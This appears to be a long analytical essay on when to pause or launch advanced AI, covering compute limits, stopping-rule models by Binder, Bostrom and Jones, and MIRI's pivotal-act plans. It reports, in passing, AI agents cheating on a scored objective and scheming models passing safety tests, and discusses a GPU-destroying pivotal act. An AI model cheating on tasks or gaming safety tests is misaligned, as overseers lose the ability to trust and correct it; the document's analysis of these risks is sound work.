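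Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk from AI probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI at about human level has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because its developers still have far more physical power. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, somewhat weaker systems will probably have worked out how to supervise and align it. In between, AIs may automate capabilities research faster than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to score. The weak-to-strong experiment is consistent with this, since the agents excelled at an alignment problem that the researchers had chosen because it had a single objective score.

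The argument for a lower tax after the peak is weaker than the argument for a peak. It assumes that moderately superintelligent AIs will do honest and competent safety work, which the iterated process itself has to establish. A new type of AI could also make the earlier methods useless.

If the curve has this shape, the best place to hold is just below the peak. Holding much earlier could waste time, because some safety work may not be possible until AI reaches a certain level. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should expect to hold too early or too late, and holding too late is far more dangerous. Past the peak, the curve doesn't require the process to continue until technology is complete. Developers could stop as soon as they had reliable methods and the world could keep paying for them.

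Someone would still have to bear the final tax forever. Cotton-Barratt points out that even a 5% tax could be hard to sustain, because competition eventually has time to take effect. The required tax also depends on how much risk is acceptable, so a curve drawn for a 1% chance of catastrophe could badly underestimate the tax needed for existential security. For AI, the curves for these two standards may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

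### Measuring the distance to a physical limit

A rule that ended the process at technological maturity would need a way to recognise when technology is mature. Nobody can list the inventions still to come, but physics limits some kinds of performance, such as how little energy a chip can use per operation, and engineers can measure how far current technology is from those limits.

Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is:

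1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

An arithmetic operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one erases at least 8 bits, and its intermediate steps erase a few more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, rounds the total to 10 bits. The minimum energy for an 8-bit operation is then about 2.9 × 10^−20 joules.

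For comparison, NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips at 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so each operation uses:

10^8 ÷ (7 × 10^20) ≈ 1.4 × 10^−13 joules

That figure, which includes the energy for cooling and networking, is about 5 million times the minimum. The chip alone uses about 3.6 million times the minimum, based on the 1.8 kilowatts that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reported before launch. Both estimates use NVIDIA's maximum speeds, and real workloads are less efficient.

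Nearly all current chips use a type of circuit called CMOS, which may not get near the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS can get. Storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and charging the wires between transistors takes more. The paper's central estimate is for 4-bit operations. The middle row below adjusts it to 8 bits, using the paper's assumption that energy grows with the square of the precision.

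| | Energy per 8-bit operation | Multiple of the Landauer minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre | 1.4 × 10^−13 J | 5 million |
| Estimated CMOS limit | 9 × 10^−16 J | 30,000 |
| Landauer minimum, 10 erasures | 2.9 × 10^−20 J | 1 |

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), energy efficiency doubles roughly every two years. At 40% a year, chips would reach the estimated CMOS limit in about 15 years and the Landauer minimum in about 46, though passing the CMOS limit would require a different type of circuit. The Landauer minimum applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in theory use less energy.

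The gap of 5 million is strong evidence that computing hardware is far from mature. It isn't a measure of how dangerous the remaining progress is, because a more efficient chip can run the same harmless program with fewer resources. Closing the gap wouldn't prove that technology is mature, since there would still be software to improve.

Forethought estimates how much further AI could go in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Better chips could contribute about 6 factors of ten, building more of them with energy captured on Earth another 5, and better software about 12. The software figure is much less certain because software has no equivalent of Landauer's principle. Forethought bases it on a comparison with the human brain, which it takes to learn from about 10^24 operations in a lifetime. A hypothetical AI trained with 10^29 operations would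 be 5 factors of ten less efficient if each of its operations were as useful as one in the brain. Forethought adds 4 to 10 more because evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design and people spend little of their lives in focused study. The total is 23 factors of ten, or 32 if solar panels in space captured all the sun's energy.

### Plateaus that look like the end

Progress can stall long before it reaches a physical limit, and Forethought includes diminishing returns and regulation among the possible causes. Suppose chips reach the CMOS limit in the early 2040s and efficiency then stays flat for ten years. Anyone who looked only at the trend might conclude that the technology was complete, although each operation would still use 30,000 times the Landauer minimum. A practical reversible chip could then restart progress.

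Whether and how progress in AI software can restart depends on why it stopped. If it stopped for lack of computing power, more chips or electricity will restart it. If it stopped for lack of ideas, one good idea could be enough, and that idea might come from AIs that already exist. If it reached a true physical limit, nothing will restart it. A rule that ends the process when AI software stops improving has to allow for progress restarting in the first two cases.

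One way to test why progress has stalled is to give researchers ten times as much computing power. If progress resumes, they were short of computing power. If it doesn't, and performance is still far from any known limit, they are probably short of ideas. But running this test means trying to build more capable AI, which a halt is supposed to prevent. A developer therefore has more reason to avoid checking whether a next generation is possible the more dangerous it thinks that generation would be.

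The two kinds of plateau also need different monitoring. New chip factories and power stations take years to build and are hard to hide, so outsiders would have some warning before a shortage of computing power ended. A shortage of ideas could end suddenly with one new idea, and the people who had it might be the only ones who knew.

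## Working out when further delay costs more than it saves

A developer that pauses just below a dangerous level of capability has to decide how long to wait. Each extra year of safety work makes the next step less risky, but humanity remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime, including war, engineered pandemics and other developers' AI. Eventually another year adds more risk than it removes. Several researchers have tried to calculate when that happens. Most treat the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either succeeds or ends in catastrophe, although a real launch would probably be more gradual.

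### The marginal stopping rule

Let h be the background hazard rate, here the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from anything except the launch. Let P(t) be the chance that a launch at time t causes one. If a successful launch ends the danger for good, humanity succeeds by surviving until the launch and then getting the launch right:

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best moment where:

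rate at which P falls ÷ (1 − P) = h

While the left side is larger than h, it's better to wait. We divide by 1 − P because a background catastrophe only makes the outcome worse in cases where the launch would have gone well.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives this rule and a shortcut. Since 1 − P is never more than 1, waiting a little longer is always better while the launch risk is falling by more percentage points a year than h. For example, if h is 0.1% a year and safety work is cutting the launch risk by 0.5 percentage points a year, waiting is better whatever the exact launch risk is.

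Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate r of 0.3 a year, so that it loses about a quarter of its value every year. The rule then gives a launch threshold of h ÷ (h + r). With h at 0.1% a year:

threshold = 0.001 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 0.3%

best wait = ln(0.2 ÷ 0.00332) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 13.7 years

This gives humanity a 98.3% chance of success, compared with 80% for launching immediately. With h at 1% a year, the threshold is about 3%, the best wait is about 6 years and the chance of success is 91%.

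In the first case, launching too late lowers the chance of success less than launching too early does. Launching after 8 years lowers it by 0.9 percentage points, while launching after 20 years lowers it by less than 0.4.

The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a stopping condition based on it, unlike one that sets a date, still works if the first estimate of that risk was wrong or the safety research goes badly.

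In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so the threshold for launching is a risk of about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because otherwise catastrophe is certain. That doesn't follow if the world can reach existential security some other way. For example, if the background risk over all future time came to 1% and nobody could get the launch risk below 2%, the best choice would be never to launch.

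The rule also assumes that success removes the whole background hazard. If success only reduces the hazard from h to h₁, and the aim is to maximise humanity's expected survival time, the threshold becomes (h − h₁) ÷ (h + r). Removing half the hazard therefore justifies half as much launch risk, which adds 2.3 years to the wait in the worked example. If the AI would remove none of the hazard, there is no safety reason to accept any launch risk.

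Individual governments and companies may have a much higher threshold for acceptable launch risk than humanity does. At Binder's rate of safety progress, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch at once, though humanity would do better to wait for 1%. But in the same model, without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later at 9%. The technique only does harm if something, such as a treaty or a more patient rival, would have stopped that later launch.

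### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks the same question from a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might be born later. He leaves analysis from that stance for future work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

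About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

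(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, launching is better if x < 1 − (q₀m₁ ÷ q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life at the same quality, the limit would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure holds only if waiting is not an option. Once Bostrom allows a delay, the launch threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). This is the same rule as for humanity's survival, except that the background hazard is ordinary death instead of extinction. For existing people that hazard is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the 0.1% in the first worked example. With the same starting risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, they should wait 3.3 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 7.5%.

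Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. These are some of them:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
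| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table gives 14.3 years where it should give 31.4. A commenter found the error by recalculating the figure from Bostrom's formula. The longest delays come when progress is slow but real, because very fast progress soon finishes the work and waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress.

The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years has little effect on the worked example, although it looks arbitrary and one commenter suspected that it was driving the results. Raising it to a million years shortens the wait only from 3.3 years to 3.2, because what matters is reaching the new era at all.

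### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then discounts future years of life at 3%, so each year counts for about 3% less than the year before. This reduces the value of a 1,400-year life from 35 times that of a 40-year life to only 1.8 times, which leaves less to gain from a gamble and more reason to wait.

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, delays get even shorter, but only up to a point. In the worked example with discounting, even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching would be justified only once the risk fell below about 15%, which would take ten months. A large enough difference in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

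The last change is diminishing returns to extra life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and Bostrom uses health-economics research to estimate how strong this caution is. The table adds the three changes one after another, with launch risk falling by 10% a year:

| Starting risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing returns | Risk at launch in the last model |
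|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Now | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

The delays are fairly stable, but the risk at launch is also consistently very high. An 18% chance of killing everyone is acceptable in this model because existing people would lose more than they gained by waiting longer.

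These are averages, and people's interests differ. In the worked example without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 4.6 years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

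### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. Bostrom models this by dividing the time before launch into the period until AGI (artificial general intelligence) is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause before full deployment. During the pause, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. On this schedule, the first 3.6 months of the pause remove about 30% of the risk, and the first 1.3 years remove nearly half.

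In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause between AGI's arrival and its launch is about nine months. With a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and with a 95% risk it is 5 years. If the decision-maker can also make AGI arrive sooner, doing so is often best. In the 20% case, the best choice is then to skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

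The recommended pauses largely follow from the model's assumptions. Many last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down. The idea of pausing late is plausible if having a finished system makes safety research much faster, but the model provides no evidence that it does. In the iterated process, moving quickly until the system is finished also leaves less time for the earlier generations that are supposed to build up the safety methods.

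The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If AGI exists, today's risk is 50%, and risk follows the slower version of the schedule, the best pause is 1.3 years. This rises to 6.3 years if new medicine has already cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also halved. Pauses should generally be shorter if near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous.

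Another version adds safety tests. The developer doesn't initially know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with risk p fails each test with probability p. The best policy is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 points, because some systems pass their tests and are launched earlier.

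One pass on these tests barely distinguishes a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, because the first passes 90% of the time and the second passes 80%. A pass would be even weaker evidence about a scheming model, because its chance of passing wouldn't fall as it became more dangerous.

Bostrom says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. A pause can come too early, push research into secret projects or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead time for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

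### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, a delay that lets existing people die of old age can still be right if it makes humanity's survival more likely. Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays in technological development can be best for this reason. If a good future would last a billion years, postponing it by 10 million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point of extinction risk. A delay of a few decades would lose a negligible fraction of that future.

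On the impersonal view, the background hazard limits the wait, which leads back to Binder's rule. This view differs most from the person-affecting view when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% of its current value each year, launching immediately is best for existing people. For humanity, the best wait is about 79 years with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and about 760 years with a hazard of one in a million a year.

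Most people care about both existing and future people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to 6%. The sacrifice is larger than it sounds, because about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch. But Bostrom's short delays clearly depend on giving future people almost no weight.

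### How long to run a risky AI

The economist Charles Jones studies a different choice, in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a risk of extinction for every year that people use it. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, AI raises growth to 10% a year. Society should keep using it while:

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

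A year of life is worth roughly $250,000 to an American today, or about 6 years of average consumption at $40,000 a year. If the AI poses a risk of 2% a year, multiplying the risk by this value gives 12%, which is above the 10% threshold for stopping, so society should shut the AI down immediately. At a risk of 1% a year, the result is 6%, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' consumption.

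How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The row for γ = 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate, is calculated using Jones's formula. The other rows are his published results.

| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
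| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. If γ is 2, society should accept a launch risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%, because people can gain only so much from being richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer life and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

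Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, since every later generation benefits too. The 91% figure calls for the same caution as Bostrom's 97%, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Someone who values the distant future should prefer to wait if waiting makes the launch safer.

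Jones acknowledges that *The AI Dilemma* leaves out safety progress. Houlden (2024) extended the paper's model by adding the option to pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses, which had settled on local optima and missed better answers. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases where the original code didn't recommend it.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

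In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. This classification is fair to the version of the model that speeds up the first phase, but less fair to the basic model, in which the best choice is to wait more than nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, when people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit expected readers to ignore the caveats and take away a vague message that acceleration is good. Clark (2026) indeed headed a summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* with the words "so we should go for it". Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as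 the whole truth and was analysing one part of a more complicated ethical view. He thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that the choice of stance almost determines the answer. If only existing people count and only AI can save them from death, he says, they should obviously gamble on it. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though on a strictly person-affecting view, little would be wrong with it. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Both can be right, because governments can give future people much less weight than current citizens and still give them some.

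The models also treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people. One commenter thinks nearly everyone would reject certain death for 97% of people, and that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. Jones's model also treats the two as equivalent, and he concedes that treating extinction as worse could lower his limits.

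Other commenters point out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Binder's rule can include such outcomes. If extinction is valued at zero and a failed launch is as far below zero as a successful one is above it, the threshold would halve and the wait in the worked example would grow by 2.3 years.

Several people also asked why Bostrom treats extending life without superintelligence as a side case. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it has been slow. He thinks current methods of preserving people after death for later revival might already work, but hardly anyone uses them.

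### The inputs that decide the answer

Changing one input at a time in the first worked example, where the best wait is 13.7 years, gives the following:

| Input | Change | New best wait | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background hazard | From 0.1% a year to 4% | 1.8 years | Only a loose upper limit |
| Background hazard | To one in a million a year | 37 years | Only a loose upper limit |
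| Yearly rate of safety progress | From 0.3 to 0.1 | 30 years | No |
| Yearly rate of safety progress | From 0.3 to 1 | 5.3 years | No |
| Starting launch risk | From 20% to 40% | 16 years | No, only expert guesses |
| Who counts | Existing people only | 3.3 years | No, this is a value judgement |

Doubling the starting risk adds only 2.3 years to the delay, so the starting risk matters less than its prominence in public debate suggests. But the developer still has to recognise when the risk has fallen below the threshold. If it always underestimates the launch risk by a factor of ten, it will launch nearly eight years too early, when the actual risk is about 3%.

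The rate of safety progress is the hardest input to estimate. Developers can count failed audits and measure how often their models cheat, but nobody knows how a fall in those numbers changes the chance of a catastrophe. The ordinary death rate is the best-measured number in any of these models, and it has a large effect on Bostrom's result but no effect on the impersonal one.

The rule is more useful as a check on a developer who wants to launch. If the launch risk is 20% and falling at a rate of 0.3 a year, launching now makes sense for humanity only if the background hazard is at least 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5% a year. That is well above the upper limit of about 4% implied by the record since 1945, so the developer would have to explain why the coming years are so much more dangerous.

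A race could explain this. Suppose two developers each see a 10% yearly chance that the other will cause a catastrophe. Leaving aside the chance that the other succeeds, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%, so both should launch immediately if the risk from launching is 20%. If they could trust each other to wait, and the remaining hazard were 0.1% a year, both could wait until that risk fell to about 0.3%.

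## Stopping after one decisive act

Two developers who trusted each other could wait until launching was much safer. Without that trust, one of them could use an early AI to end the race, then take as long as it needed for everything else. The best-known version of this plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its researchers call the action that ends the race a pivotal act.

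### What makes an act pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers at first also used "pivotal" for existential catastrophes, but this left them without a clear word for winning. By late 2021, they used it only for events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

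The entry calls this a guarded term because people are tempted to stretch it. Someone whose project matters less than they hoped can usually find some way it might still help. For example, a researcher who studies truckers losing their jobs to robots could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. This may be true, but unemployment is one of many influences on international relations, so reducing it barely changes the odds of an arms race.

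Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace appears. Red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. It also lists achievements that would not remove the danger, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

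Most proposed pivotal acts aim to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could suddenly cause a global catastrophe with AI or a comparable technology. The acute risk period is narrower than the time of perils because it can end while slower dangers remain. Yudkowsky expects little time to act once AGI exists. He thinks that, in the best case, only a few actors would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it for all of them to be careful.

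### MIRI's plan around 2017

MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each point what would most likely have come before. In chronological order, the result was roughly this:

1. Researchers steer the field towards AI designs that people can understand and align.
2. A careful project takes the lead in AGI and knows how its system solves problems.
3. The project builds a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period.
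4. The AGI carries out a few science and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that can end the period.
5. The project uses that technology.
6. Humanity has a stable period, much like the long reflection, in which to work out what it wants.
7. Humanity acts on its conclusions.

Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI wasn't planning to do it all itself, and its research was on the first step. Bensinger also corrects people who had read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned". He means that developers should make the system as safe as they can while keeping it as weak as the task allows, because every extra capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail.

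Keeping an AI weak is not a substitute for making it safe, though. A commenter asked about a developer who knows an unsolved problem will appear at some higher level of capability and plans to stay well below that level. Bensinger replied that a developer who has to rely heavily on this plan is probably in a really bad state, because the system should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than intended. The same criticism applies to any hold that relies on the AI being too weak to do harm.

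MIRI wanted the project to have strong security, secrecy about its research, a commitment to the common good and a lead long enough to spend a lot of time on safety. The technical leaders had to be able to delete the code or abort the project if needed, without interference from non-technical managers. MIRI believed that no project in 2017 met all its conditions. It also wanted developers to be able to say what problem each part of their system was working on, which nobody can yet do for the leading models.

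### The earlier aim of a single launch

MIRI's original plan had only one stage. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do roughly what people alive now would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade because you guess they would want it if they knew what was there. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes but act only where most people's agree. It would prevent extinction, for instance, but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

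The iterated process could end with people handing the future to one AI that acts on its own from then on. Arbital calls such an AI a Sovereign. People would need to agree only on a method for working out what is good, not on the answer. But the first attempt would have to succeed, and Arbital considers building a Sovereign far too hard for a first AI. The Sovereign's task has no end, and even a phrase like "know more" involves value judgements that the AI would need to understand before it could start.

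Trying repeatedly wouldn't solve this. Arbital warns that if a project rejected a dozen versions before one looked right, that version would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Bowman's repeated audits have the same weakness.

A flaw that Thomas Cederborg noticed shows how easily such a design can go wrong. In one method for combining people's wishes, everyone's representatives negotiate, and if the talks fail, a random person gets control. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and an empty future is worth zero. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is:

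0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Everyone else would be better off with an empty future, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating a hell. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this rules out the method. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, isn't smart enough to implement the plan.

### Why one stage became three

MIRI (2016) already described optimistic scenarios in stages, beginning with a research community that understands the problems and develops formal tools. Around that time, MIRI stopped aiming to build a Sovereign first. Arbital advised that if AGI might be 20 years away or less, the first AGI should do a relatively simple pivotal task. Under that plan, people could agree in advance to try extrapolated volition next.

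In the comments on Bensinger's post, a reader called Issa asked why MIRI's plan had grown from one stage (a Sovereign) to two (a task AGI, then a Sovereign) and apparently to three (a minimal aligned AGI, then a task AGI, then a Sovereign). Issa also asked why there should be three stages rather than two or four, and thought MIRI hadn't explained even the first change.

The third stage may differ only in wording, since "minimal" describes how capable a system is and "task-directed" describes what it is for, and one system could be both. The reason for going from one stage to two is clearer. MIRI's researchers came to expect that building a safe Sovereign would take decades of experience with working AGI, while the first developers might have only months or a few years before someone else caused a disaster. They needed a stage whose only purpose was to provide more time.

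An extra stage is worth adding if it reduces the risk from the other stages by more than the risk it adds. Suppose launching a Sovereign immediately carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. Three stages with an independent 10% risk each carry a total risk of 27%. But if each stage's risk is above about 21%, the three-stage plan is riskier than launching immediately.

### The stopping condition this provides

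Under this plan, developers stop building more capable AI as soon as one system can safely carry out a task that ends the acute risk period, and then have it carry out that task. The AI only has to be good enough for that one bounded task, so it doesn't have to know what is good or be safe to leave in charge of anything else. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for even less, only good reason to believe that an AI capable of a pivotal act won't kill literally everyone, and he thinks even that is too difficult at present.

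Unlike "continue until it is safe enough", this rule limits how capable the last AI should be. But someone has to check whether the system can do the task, whether it can do so safely, and whether the effect will last. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that people often forget that the effect must last, and use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. According to one reply, a six-year delay can be pivotal if there is a second plan that works within six years. Without one, the delay has to last as long as it takes to find a solution.

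Suppose the time the second plan takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years. A six-year delay gives the plan a 45% chance of finishing, while a 30-year delay gives it 95%. A project that doesn't know how long the second plan will take can't tell whether its act is pivotal.

MIRI wanted the project to keep its research secret, which would also make outside review difficult. The people most eager to act could therefore end up judging whether they were ready.

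### Is a bounded task easier to align?

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to think so. A task AGI can ask its users questions before and during the work. It needs only enough power for the job, and the job has an end. People have to describe only one task, not everything they value. Even so, by Arbital's estimate, this would only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

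Paul Christiano was sceptical in the comments. He imagined taking a task AGI that asks people for instructions and replacing most of its questions with predictions of their answers. He argued that the new system would be more dangerous only if it predicted badly, and that an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to know that they don't want to die. He also doubted that an AI could avoid doing harm without being good at such predictions. If he is right, insisting on explicit instructions adds little safety and makes the AI much slower, because people have to take part in every decision.

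Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI searching for plans that people would approve might correctly predict that they would mistakenly approve a plan that would kill everyone. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a cautious task AGI. Christiano's objection doesn't really contradict this, because he was comparing two kinds of AI that both do short-term jobs for people. The loss of speed also matters less if the AI has only one job to do.

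There is also an argument that the Sovereign is the easier target, because "do this without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds, while "what does this person want?" might have a short mathematical definition. But a superintelligence could create situations nobody has ever faced, and no one could check whether it had correctly worked out what people would want in them.

A bounded task is therefore probably easier than an open-ended mission, but it is much less clear that any task is both safe and powerful enough. Arbital points out that Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both perfectly safe, but neither can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual toy example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He says he wouldn't do this, partly because machines that operate in the open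 air would need an enormous amount of alignment work.

A limited goal also doesn't guarantee honest work. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment had a single scored objective, and some still cheated. A bounded task may be easier to specify, but people still have to make the AI do what they specified.

### The effects of planning such an act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. He had heard dozens of people argue that the first developer of AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. They reasoned that AGI could cause extinction, and that even if the first one is safe, someone will eventually build an unsafe one if the world allows it. Critch accepts these premises but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer with such impressive technology could show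 it to influential outsiders and help them regulate AI.

A company planning to act by force needs staff willing to work against the rest of the world. Critch expects that other institutions will stop cooperating with the company and that its staff will start distrusting one another. If the team gets the power to act, it will feel pressure to do so before anyone can intervene. Rivals will hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and their safety, and race harder.

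This fear could lead developers to accept more risk. In the earlier example of two racing developers, if the yearly chance that the rival causes a catastrophe doubled from 10% to 20%, each developer would accept a launch risk of 40% instead of 25%.

Critch objects to AGI companies planning to build ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, though he doesn't object to humanity having them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that the world could reach an equally decisive result by politically acceptable means, through a pivotal process in which many states and companies each contribute a part. For example, one might design devices for disabling runaway AI hardware, and others might install them in their own territory.

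Yudkowsky doubts that any strong enough measure, including the one in Critch's example, would be politically acceptable. A commenter on the earlier essay says that people plan these acts because they don't expect institutions like the UN to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Adding steps could also backfire if it slows the most careful project while a careless one continues.

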